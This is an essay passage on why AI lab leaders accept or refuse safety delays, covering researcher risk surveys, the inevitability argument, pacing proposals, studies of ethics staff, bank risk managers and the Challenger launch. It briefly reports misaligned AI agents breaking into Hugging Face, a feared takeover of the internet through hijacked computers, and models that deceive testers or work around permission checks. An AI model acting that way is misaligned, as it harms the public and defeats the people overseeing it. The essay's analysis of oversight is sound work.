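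A follow-up survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 is apparently still the latest on this scale. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues again report median estimates of 5 and 10 percent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and 70 percent wanted safety research given higher priority. Only about 15 percent of those contacted took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. The results are also three years old and predate the events that alarmed staff at the labs in 2026.

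The median answer is still high enough to justify testing. Suppose the 5 percent covers 100 equally risky future releases, so that each has a 0.05 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In the worked example at *D* = 1, testing is then worth some delay if the harm would exceed $12 billion, and extinction would be far worse than that. Leaders who skip the tests because they doubt the danger must be much more skeptical than the typical researcher in the survey. Other leaders who skip them must have a different reason, perhaps a far higher cost of delay, a low opinion of the tests, or a decision to ignore other people's losses.

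## The belief that advanced AI will be built anyway

A leader can believe that AI might kill everyone and still keep building it, on the grounds that somebody else will build it anyway. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's staff as thinking roughly this way when he resigned. Spelled out, the inevitability argument is:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whatever our lab does.
2. Our lab is more careful than the one that would probably take its place.
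3. Being at the front gives us influence over how AI turns out.
4. So we should not fall behind for the sake of safety.

In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable," as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable." He thought the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that authoritarian countries would continue even if every company in the democracies stopped.

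### Inevitable eventually or inevitable soon

Even if somebody will build advanced AI anyway, that could happen by 2028 or by 2060, and a lab that can't prevent it may still be able to postpone it. In 1974, leading biologists voluntarily paused some gene-splicing experiments because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They resumed under agreed safety rules within about two years, so the pause delayed genetic engineering a little but didn't prevent it. AI labs would find a similar pause much harder, because the biologists were few and had little money at stake.

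How long one lab could postpone advanced AI depends on how close the others are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. So if the leading lab stopped for good, another would probably reach the same point a few months later. If all the US labs stopped, a Chinese lab might need up to a year. The delays may be longer than these figures suggest, because trailing labs can learn from leading ones, for example by training on their models' outputs (distillation), and would lose that help if the leaders stopped.

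Amodei himself gives a reason to think that the date matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to teach anyone much about misbehavior. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By September 2026, he thought that models had become a "gold mine" for such research, and that an extra year or two before they reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a lab that believes advanced AI will be built anyway still has a strong reason to slow it down.

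Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants US labs to pause research now, as a signal to China, and negotiate an international deal. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

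In November, Amodei again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others would do. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how long a slowdown would have to last to make the risk very small, and about whether a pause is feasible and desirable. Its feasibility depends partly on whether China would slow down too, and there is little evidence about that. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests some room for cooperation, but a hotline would not require either country to slow down.

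### Which lab is the careful one

If five labs each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started xAI after breaking with OpenAI. Each new lab added a competitor, and in the Chicago model, every firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed when there are more competitors.

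A lab that took the argument seriously would also stand aside for a more careful lab. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with it and start assisting it. But OpenAI would have to decide that the rival is careful enough, which no lab has much incentive to do.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led one of its research infrastructure teams. He quit about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, on November 26, 2026. Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because it justifies its own speed by distrusting them. He thinks individuals feel this incentive too, because people who care about doing good find it painful to consider that their work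 might be harmful. He writes that he didn't see how motivated his own reasoning had been until he left.

Anthropic may well be more careful than its rivals, even if it has an incentive to believe this. Zarkesh credits it with valuable alignment research and important precedents on safety and transparency. But the most careful lab could still be far too careless, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The difference in care between Anthropic and its rivals can also shrink without Anthropic changing its opinion of them. Amodei warned against treating the break-in at Hugging Face as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

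### Anthropic's case for staying at the front

Amodei's position is more careful than simply arguing that advanced AI will be built anyway. He defends a "Race to the Top," in which rivals copy a careful lab's practices, and rejects rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. The Race to the Top relies on competition for recruits, published safety techniques that any company can adopt, and detailed accounts of risk that help the public judge the industry. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead to stay true to its mission.

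He also thinks that holding back harms people. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If so, many people could die because of a year's delay, and those who weigh only the risks of going ahead are leaving out these deaths.

The best recent evidence for the Race to the Top comes from embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them without waiting for anyone else. By September 12, Altman had replied that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). A White House accord later backed similar steps for the whole industry. OpenAI might have done this anyway, since Altman said the company had been discussing for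 weeks how to pace AI, but Amodei's theory predicts this sequence.

Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the technology itself, giving Chinese labs models to distill, and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. Amodei acknowledges that accelerating the race is a drawback of leading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a lab can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker.

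Invented numbers help to compare the influence with the added speed. Suppose advanced AI would cause a catastrophe with probability 10 percent if the careful lab built it first, and 20 percent if a rival did. If the careful lab hangs back, it has a 10 percent chance of being first and no influence on its rivals. The overall risk is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20, or 19 percent. If it stays at the front, its chance of being first rises to 30 percent, and its example lowers the risk if a rival is first to 19 percent. The overall risk is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 19, or 16.3 percent.

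Staying at the front therefore lowers the risk by 2.7 percentage points, as long as it doesn't change when AI arrives. But suppose each extra month of safety research would lower the risk by half a point, whoever wins. The careful lab's presence at the front would then raise the risk overall if it brought AI forward by more than 5.4 months. Nobody has a good estimate of how far Anthropic's presence has brought AI forward, so it is hard to be confident about the net effect in either direction.

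### How the argument raises the bar for a delay

Even if a lab should stay near the front, it doesn't follow that it should refuse every delay. Suppose that six extra weeks of safety work would lower the careful lab's chance of being first from 30 percent to 27 percent. With the rivals' risk at 19 percent, the delay pays if it reduces the lab's own risk from 10 percent to below 9. In general, if the rivals' risk is *R* percent, the delay has to reduce the lab's own risk by at least this many percentage points:

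(*R* − 10)/9

| Rivals' risk | Reduction in its own risk that the lab needs |
|---|---|
| 12% | 0.2 points |
| 19% | 1.0 point |
| 40% | 3.3 points |

A delay is much harder to justify when a lab's leaders have a low opinion of their rivals. With the same test results, a safety team could get a six-week delay from leaders who think rival labs are nearly as careful as their own, but not from leaders who think those labs are reckless. If the rivals accept the same delay, the lab does not fall behind, and any reduction in its own risk is enough to justify waiting.

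Zarkesh describes something like this at Anthropic. He writes that he was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that might make the company fall behind. He says that Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should do capabilities research, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and over time came to see progress toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He lists the pause commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competition. Another was a decision, which Anthropic reversed, to stop offering zero data retention, under which a lab does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Misuse teams presumably find abuse harder to investigate without those records.

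The same belief gives leaders a good reason to spend money on safety. A lab that justifies its existence by being more careful than its rivals needs research to make that true, and it also hopes to influence those rivals by publishing its research. Anthropic has recently moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, according to Zarkesh. Alignment researchers probably gain the most, since their work can continue while the lab trains its next model. Testers who want to delay a release gain much less, because they need time. A safety team can therefore grow every year without finding it any easier to postpone a launch.

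Zarkesh is one former employee who worked on capabilities and infrastructure, so he may not have seen how most release decisions were made. His account of the high bar is also an impression, and he doesn't list delays that safety staff requested and were refused. But he had little obvious reason to flatter the company's critics, and he gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its recent sacrifices.

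### A belief that can make itself true

When a lab's leaders predict that other labs will keep developing advanced AI, they are partly predicting what those labs' leaders believe. If the leaders of every lab expect the others to continue, they all continue, and the prediction comes true even if they would all have preferred to stop together. The belief also discourages work that could prove it wrong, since few engineers will design inspections for an agreement they consider impossible.

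This has limits, because advanced AI would be worth a great deal of money whether or not people believed it was inevitable, and China's government does not base its plans on what a San Francisco lab believes. If even one capable developer would continue whatever the others did, advanced AI will be built, although the others can still affect when.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than the competition. But he thinks anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances." A leader who calls the race inevitable and does nothing to end it fails that standard, even if their lab is the most careful in the world.

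By the summer of 2026, leaders and staff at the labs were trying to change the circumstances. In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development, provided that several well-resourced labs in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). On July 28, employees of the leading labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed (Fortune, 2026).

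The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not yet for a slowdown. Some went further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

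The signatories accepted that no lab could slow down alone without falling behind, but their request for tools to slow the whole industry suggests they thought a collective slowdown was possible. Signing carried little risk, though, because the request didn't commit any company to anything, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

### Pachocki, Amodei and Altman on slowing down

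On September 6, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped "for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established." Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, understood him to mean that OpenAI would hold back on its own when it had to, but couldn't solve the problem alone.

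Pachocki also expected confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress. If OpenAI's leaders act on that expectation, the staff who judge whether monitoring works will have a say in how fast the company scales, which is more influence than a review just before launch can give them.

He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems." Kahn calls this circular because it answers dangerous AI with more powerful AI. It isn't quite circular if the danger comes from other people's AI, since a hospital under attack by hackers could use a better model to find its own security holes before they do. The argument is much weaker if the danger is that the defender's own model will misbehave. It also depends on the claim that advanced AI will be built anyway, since the defenses are needed only if someone builds the dangerous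 systems.

Amodei's essay followed within a week. He called on companies to slow down for two reasons. AI's ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about that summer, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of AI agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his plan, labs would first take in embedded evaluators. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

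According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman agreed about pacing but stressed that it does not mean stopping, and he worried that a few organizations would end up with too much power over AI. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI," but they also proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. In *Today's AI safety posts*, Reece (2026) thinks that Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how far it gets ahead of people.

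### Six weeks and 14 days

Amodei published his second essay on the same day. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights against theft. The delay was a harder test of the inevitability argument than any letter could be. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where rivals are so close.

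As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it for capabilities research. The wait is supposed to stop a new model from immediately improving its successor and give people time to study the new model first. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Lifland's group estimated how much these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities.

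| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI automates AI research | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research |
| The same 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all office work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research |
| The same 60-to-90-day wait | About 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all office work |

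The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The six weeks shrink to a few days largely because Anthropic's other research continues, so when training starts in January, the staff can use whatever they have learned since November. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies again to every new model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result is not an independent check. They point out that even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

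These estimates are of how long the measures postpone dangerous capabilities, which was not the main purpose of the training delay. If better security stops a foreign government from stealing the model, a six-week delay could be very worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The small estimate also suggests that Anthropic lost little of its technical position by delaying. The delay is therefore decent evidence that a leading lab will accept a late start for the sake of safety, but much weaker evidence that it would accept falling behind.

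Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against leaders who tell a safety team that the market would punish any delay.

A longer slowdown would need rules that rivals also accept, and each lab has reason to prefer rules that suit it. In November, OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and Pachocki proposed that labs agree not to go past a shared limit until they could understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought such a limit would be good but worse than the alternatives, partly because labs could game it. For example, a model trained never to use the letter Z could be extremely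 capable and still score badly at predicting ordinary text.

Zarkesh called OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch," because labs guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also thought that OpenAI might favor a limit based on perplexity because it would help OpenAI compete. He worried that almost any rule will face reasonable objections, and that Anthropic's staff may not be able to tell those objections from the wish to stay ahead. A lab that distrusts its rivals could reject every proposal for a sound reason and never slow down.

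## What studies of organizations found about safety and ethics staff

Even when a lab's leaders want to be careful, people below them have to find the problems, and other people, usually on product teams, have to fix them. Researchers have studied how well this works mainly by interviewing the people involved, mostly ethics and "responsible AI" staff at technology companies.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. Ahlawat and colleagues found their 26 interviewees through LinkedIn, personal contacts and referrals, and finished in July 2023. Anthropic published its first safety framework two months later, so both studies describe an earlier period.

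For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming (attacking an AI system on purpose to find its flaws) or closely related work. For *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, without conducting interviews.

| Study | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviews, plus about 40 hours at industry talks and conferences in 2022 | Many people refused to talk; one coauthor worked at Google |
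| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 interviews with US staff at eight companies | Only the ethics staff's side of each dispute |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 interviews in China | Five interviewees were university researchers; more than half had under a year's experience |
| Frimpong | Public documents on four companies | One person did all the analysis; the companies already had known disputes |

### Decoupling

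Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organization's official policies and what it does or achieves. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

Researchers who study organizations distinguish policy–practice decoupling, in which staff don't follow a policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it makes little difference. A lab would show policy–practice decoupling if its safety framework required tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons and nobody ran them. It would show means–ends decoupling if testers ran them before every launch but nobody with power over the launch read the results. An auditor who checked only whether the tests took place would detect only the first problem.

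Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to means–ends decoupling, partly because its results are hard to measure. They also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is too small to prove much, but a team is unlikely to change products if the product managers have never heard of it.

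In Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over getting them fixed. An engineer whose team had built a fairness measure into the company's testing platform said that "having people take action on it" was another matter.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an ethics team has an 80 percent chance of hearing about a launch in time, then a 70 percent chance of getting proper access to the product, a 60 percent chance of finding a given serious flaw, and a 30 percent chance of persuading the product team to fix it. About 10 percent of serious flaws would get fixed. Better tests that find the flaw 90 percent of the time would raise this to about 15 percent. Doubling the chance that the product team acts, while keeping the old tests, would raise it to about 20 percent.

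### What ethics staff lacked

Most of the staff who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues had no real authority over the products they examined. Product managers made the decisions, and ethics staff often couldn't say how they made them. Several thought it was right for managers to decide. One complained that product teams compromised ethics to move faster but accepted that managers should have the last word, since a model also has to be useful and affordable.

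At one company, ethics staff wanted a new generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because people might misuse the answers. The product team saw the ability to answer these requests as a selling point and kept it. In return, the team accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system, which it chose.

Staff also ran out of time, sometimes because nobody had told them the release date. A product manager who tried to keep track of other teams' launches said that these dates were sometimes secret. Product teams worked toward goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. The short timelines favored quick patches over thorough repairs. Before public demonstrations of a flagship product, one company added a list of blocked terms so hastily that it broke other systems.

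Some interviewees described product managers racing to add generative AI to everything, and staff at more than one company said that problems that later made the news had been known before release. This is evidence that people felt competitive pressure and linked it to weaker review. But Ahlawat and colleagues didn't compare hurried companies with unhurried ones, and product teams also have deadlines in less competitive markets.

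Ethics staff sometimes struggled to get access to the systems they needed to audit. One product team didn't give them a connection matching the one customers used, so they could audit the system properly only by writing programs to scrape data from it. Elsewhere, nobody fully understood a model because its developers had left. Much of this looks more like neglect than obstruction, since product teams gained nothing by explaining their systems to people who might find fault with them.

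Ethics teams depended heavily on particular executives, whose backing brought staff and money for expensive work such as building new datasets. One engineer said the teams existed at "the whims of people in power." Several interviewees lost their jobs before or after they took part in the study. At one company that had laid off a senior ethics employee, an interviewee was continuing some of the work as an informal volunteer. The layoffs show that executives thought they could do without ethics staff, but not that they singled them out, because technology companies were cutting all kinds of staff at the time.

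The weakness that matters most for catastrophic risk is that it is hard to argue from harm that hasn't happened. Interviewees told Ahlawat and colleagues that many product leaders regarded their concerns as hypothetical. An intern told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. When a company launches a product unless somebody proves it would cause harm, any uncertainty makes it harder for worried staff to stop the launch.

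### What worked

Ethics staff made the most progress when they appealed to the law. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. In 2023, ethics staff relied largely on privacy and civil rights law, or on rules they expected to come.

Ethics staff also presented harms as product defects. A PhD student who had worked at several companies told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" because she thought the words were loaded, and that she instead offered to help teams make a better product. This worked well for problems such as false or abusive output, which customers dislike.

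Ethics staff had more freedom to act than usual during a crisis. Product teams became more willing to work with one engineer's team during elections and unrest, and a tool the team had built to identify sensitive content later grew into a larger project. The added power usually faded, though changes made during a crisis sometimes lasted.

These tactics limited what the staff could ask for, which is why Ahlawat and colleagues use the term "minimum viable ethics." A product manager working on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get such work started if it had a real downside for the product and there was no legal risk in the near or medium term. Staff also found it hard to justify projects that would help only a small group of users, and some teams had moved so much effort to legal compliance that other work suffered.

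Required reviews helped, although they did not end disputes over who owned the product. At some companies, senior leaders read the review documents closely and asked whether teams had selected flattering data. Reviewers could insist on essential fixes before launch and schedule slower ones for later releases. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend tracking what happens after a review, for example how often a company approves an update that failed its bias test. That count would measure influence better than the number of reviews does, but few labs publish anything like it.

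They also found that new technical tools needed less support from senior management than new procedures did. An engineer could persuade one product team to try a tool, while a compulsory review had to involve many teams and managers. If labs work the same way, alignment researchers can get a better training method adopted more easily than testers can get an extra week for testing.

### The cost of objecting

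In Ali and colleagues' study, most coworkers were friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But a former engineer and ethics worker at a large company said that sometimes no vice president would defend her team if it got in the way of a launch. Promotions depended on the company's main measures of success, such as revenue or monthly users, so a coworker who agreed with the ethics staff's objection still had a personal reason not to act on it.

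One man left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to someday notice a serious problem just before or after a launch and have to blow the whistle, and he saw no protections for whistleblowers. Interviewees thought women of color and others from marginalized groups faced greater risks, partly because they were often the ones who cared most about the work.

Frequent reorganizations made it even harder to object, because people without formal authority depend on knowing whom to ask. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the company had already tried.

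Managers can easily mistake employees' silence for safety. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed reasons people keep safety concerns to themselves, including oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and said ethical problems rarely surfaced at the company because it was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

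### Red-teamers in China

The red-teamers interviewed by Ren and colleagues usually started work after developers had built the system, and sometimes just before its release. By then, flaws in the basic design were expensive to fix. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the system's defenders) win to avoid trouble later. In another project, red-teamers testing weather prediction software paused the sensors connected to it, and angry leaders ordered them to stop the attacks.

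The attackers were also often junior. One government project set six of them against 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Ren and colleagues argue that managers resisted the findings partly because of time pressure and profit, but also because the company had already spent the money and a successful attack called earlier decisions into question. A safety team could therefore lose influence even at a lab with no close rival and leaders who fear catastrophe, because its findings are embarrassing and the work is hard to redo. Earlier testing would help regardless of what competitors did.

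An engineer at an e-commerce company thought that a firm ahead of its competitors, such as Microsoft, could emphasize security, while firms catching up only tried to avoid mistakes and keep their traffic. She said her own company aimed to be the second least compliant, because regulators would go after the worst offender. This is one employee's view of her industry, but it shows how a rule can in practice hold companies to a standard only slightly better than the worst competitor's.

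The interviewees worked on products such as online shopping, fashion and education, and some spent their time checking whether a chatbot would repeat terms from official lists of sensitive words. Their accounts are informative about managers who don't want to hear bad news, but much less so about how a leading lab handles a dangerous model.

### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Frimpong uses "ethics washing" to mean adopting ethical language, principles or committees mainly to look responsible, without changing much else. Frimpong's own term, "ethics suppression", refers to oversight that remains in place but loses its effect on decisions, even if the company sincerely supports it. This can happen because launches come faster, because reviewers can only advise, or because responsibility is spread over so many departments that nobody can settle a dispute.

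Ethics washing and competitive pressure should produce different patterns in how often product teams adopt ethics staff's recommendations. If ethics staff make ten recommendations every quarter, product teams at a company engaged in ethics washing might adopt two each time. Where competition suppresses ethics, they might adopt seven in a quiet quarter and two when a rival has just launched something. Suppression is likely at the invented lab Alder, whose leaders believe in the danger and race anyway. Birch, whose leaders doubt the danger, would be more likely to publish a good safety framework and largely ignore it.

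Frimpong had no such records and worked from company policies, public statements, journalism and academic writing. Frimpong found that oversight at Google was scattered among the engineering, legal, policy, product and research departments, while oversight at Meta tended to address problems after release instead of preventing them. Frimpong concludes that the ethics structures at all four companies were more visible than powerful.

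The choice of companies makes this conclusion much weaker than it sounds. Companies were included only if they already had documented controversies, internal dissent or ethical disputes, so a search for tension was almost bound to find some. They also had to be under strong competitive pressure, and without a company under little pressure to compare them with, nobody can tell whether competition caused the tension. Public documents also leave out launches that reviewers quietly changed, while recording disputes that leaked.

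The dates don't always fit the argument either. Much of the Google case rests on the departures of two ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT's release alarmed the company. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still took the case as a sign that mature oversight can lose influence. Counting both open conflict and its absence as support makes the argument hard to disprove. The Microsoft case also omits the company's elimination of its ethics and society team, which would have been better evidence.

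Frimpong acknowledges several of these limits and presents the work as a framework for later research. Read that way, ethics suppression is a useful hypothesis. Testing it would require a lab's internal records of what reviewers recommended, when they recommended it and what the lab did next.

### From ethics to catastrophic risk

The findings about time, access and ownership probably apply to teams working on catastrophic risk, because they don't depend on the kind of harm. An alignment researcher who learns of a launch too late can do as little about it as a fairness researcher. Like the product teams in these studies, OpenAI chose favorable numbers over a concern that was hard to measure when it overruled the testers who thought its GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

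The tactics that worked for ethics staff work less well for teams focused on catastrophic risk. Presenting a danger as a product defect works only for flaws that customers notice, which excludes most of the work on weapons. Waiting for a crisis is worse, because a team that works on extinction can't count on learning from one. But smaller incidents can help. OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face, roughly as one would expect from the 2023 interviews.

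Safety teams at the leading labs also have advantages that the ethics staff lacked. Many of the labs' leaders say publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and rival labs want to hire good alignment researchers, so a lab that ignores its researchers risks losing them. How much these advantages help is uncertain. Ali and colleagues found plenty of sympathy for ethics but little willingness to delay a launch for it, and a chief executive who fears extinction could be just as unwilling to delay one.

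### Bank risk managers in the financial crisis

Studies of banks can use data from a disaster that hit many similar companies at once, which the AI studies lack. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012), published in the *Journal of Finance* the following year, Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 large US bank holding companies that together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

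They built a yearly index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were, using six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the bank's five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in finance
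- whether the committee met more often than the average bank's

They measured the risk of large losses by the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. Across the sample, this fall averaged 4.7 percent.

In 2007 and 2008, banks that had a higher index in 2005 and 2006 saw their shares fall less on the worst days, had a smaller proportion of bad loans, and earned more on their assets. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year also went with smaller worst-day falls the next year. This held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, so lasting differences between banks can't explain it.

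Only 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one no longer distinguished a careful bank from a reckless one. The officer's rank and pay still could, since fewer than half of the banks had their chief risk officer among their five best-paid executives in 2009. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study of mortgage lenders that found fewer defaults where risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

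None of this proves that strong risk managers prevent losses. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk managers well, even if they have little effect. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade and didn't strengthen it more than other banks, which looks more like a lasting culture than learning from experience. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk can't explain the whole pattern, but they admit that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

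The safest lesson for AI labs from the bank study is that outsiders should judge a head of safety's influence by rank, pay and access to the board, and give little weight to the title. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with stronger risk management had higher share returns during the crisis, but they found no connection between the two in normal years. A lab's share price may likewise not reflect the value of its safety team until something goes wrong.

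The size of the effect in banks doesn't apply to AI labs. Banks lost money on kinds of loans and trades they had made for decades, and risk managers could set dollar limits on them. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk from a model that might deceive its testers, and share prices reflect only shareholders' losses.

### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where the cold had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

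In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the people involved had largely followed the rules, whereas many others concluded that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights. Each time, engineers and managers analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, until damage that the design had never allowed for seemed ordinary. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

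A run of successes makes the process very persuasive. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. Even if every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights would have been 0.96^24, or about 38 percent. A lab that has released 24 models without a catastrophe is in much the same position.

Vaughan's account suggests that, besides competition and skepticism, familiarity with a problem can lead an organization to discount it. Everyone at NASA knew that a shuttle could explode, but they had stopped seeing one kind of damage as a warning sign. Leaders of an AI lab could likewise sincerely believe in catastrophic risk and still approve a model that sometimes works around its permission checks, because the previous model did too and nothing bad happened.

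The engineers also had trouble proving their case overnight. They had seen the worst O-ring damage after the coldest launch, but a warmer flight had also shown some, and NASA's managers found the link to temperature unconvincing. The link was clearer in the full record, where all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. The engineers had not included the undamaged flights in their comparison. They might have done so with another week, which is a good reason to give worried staff time to test a hunch before they have to defend it.

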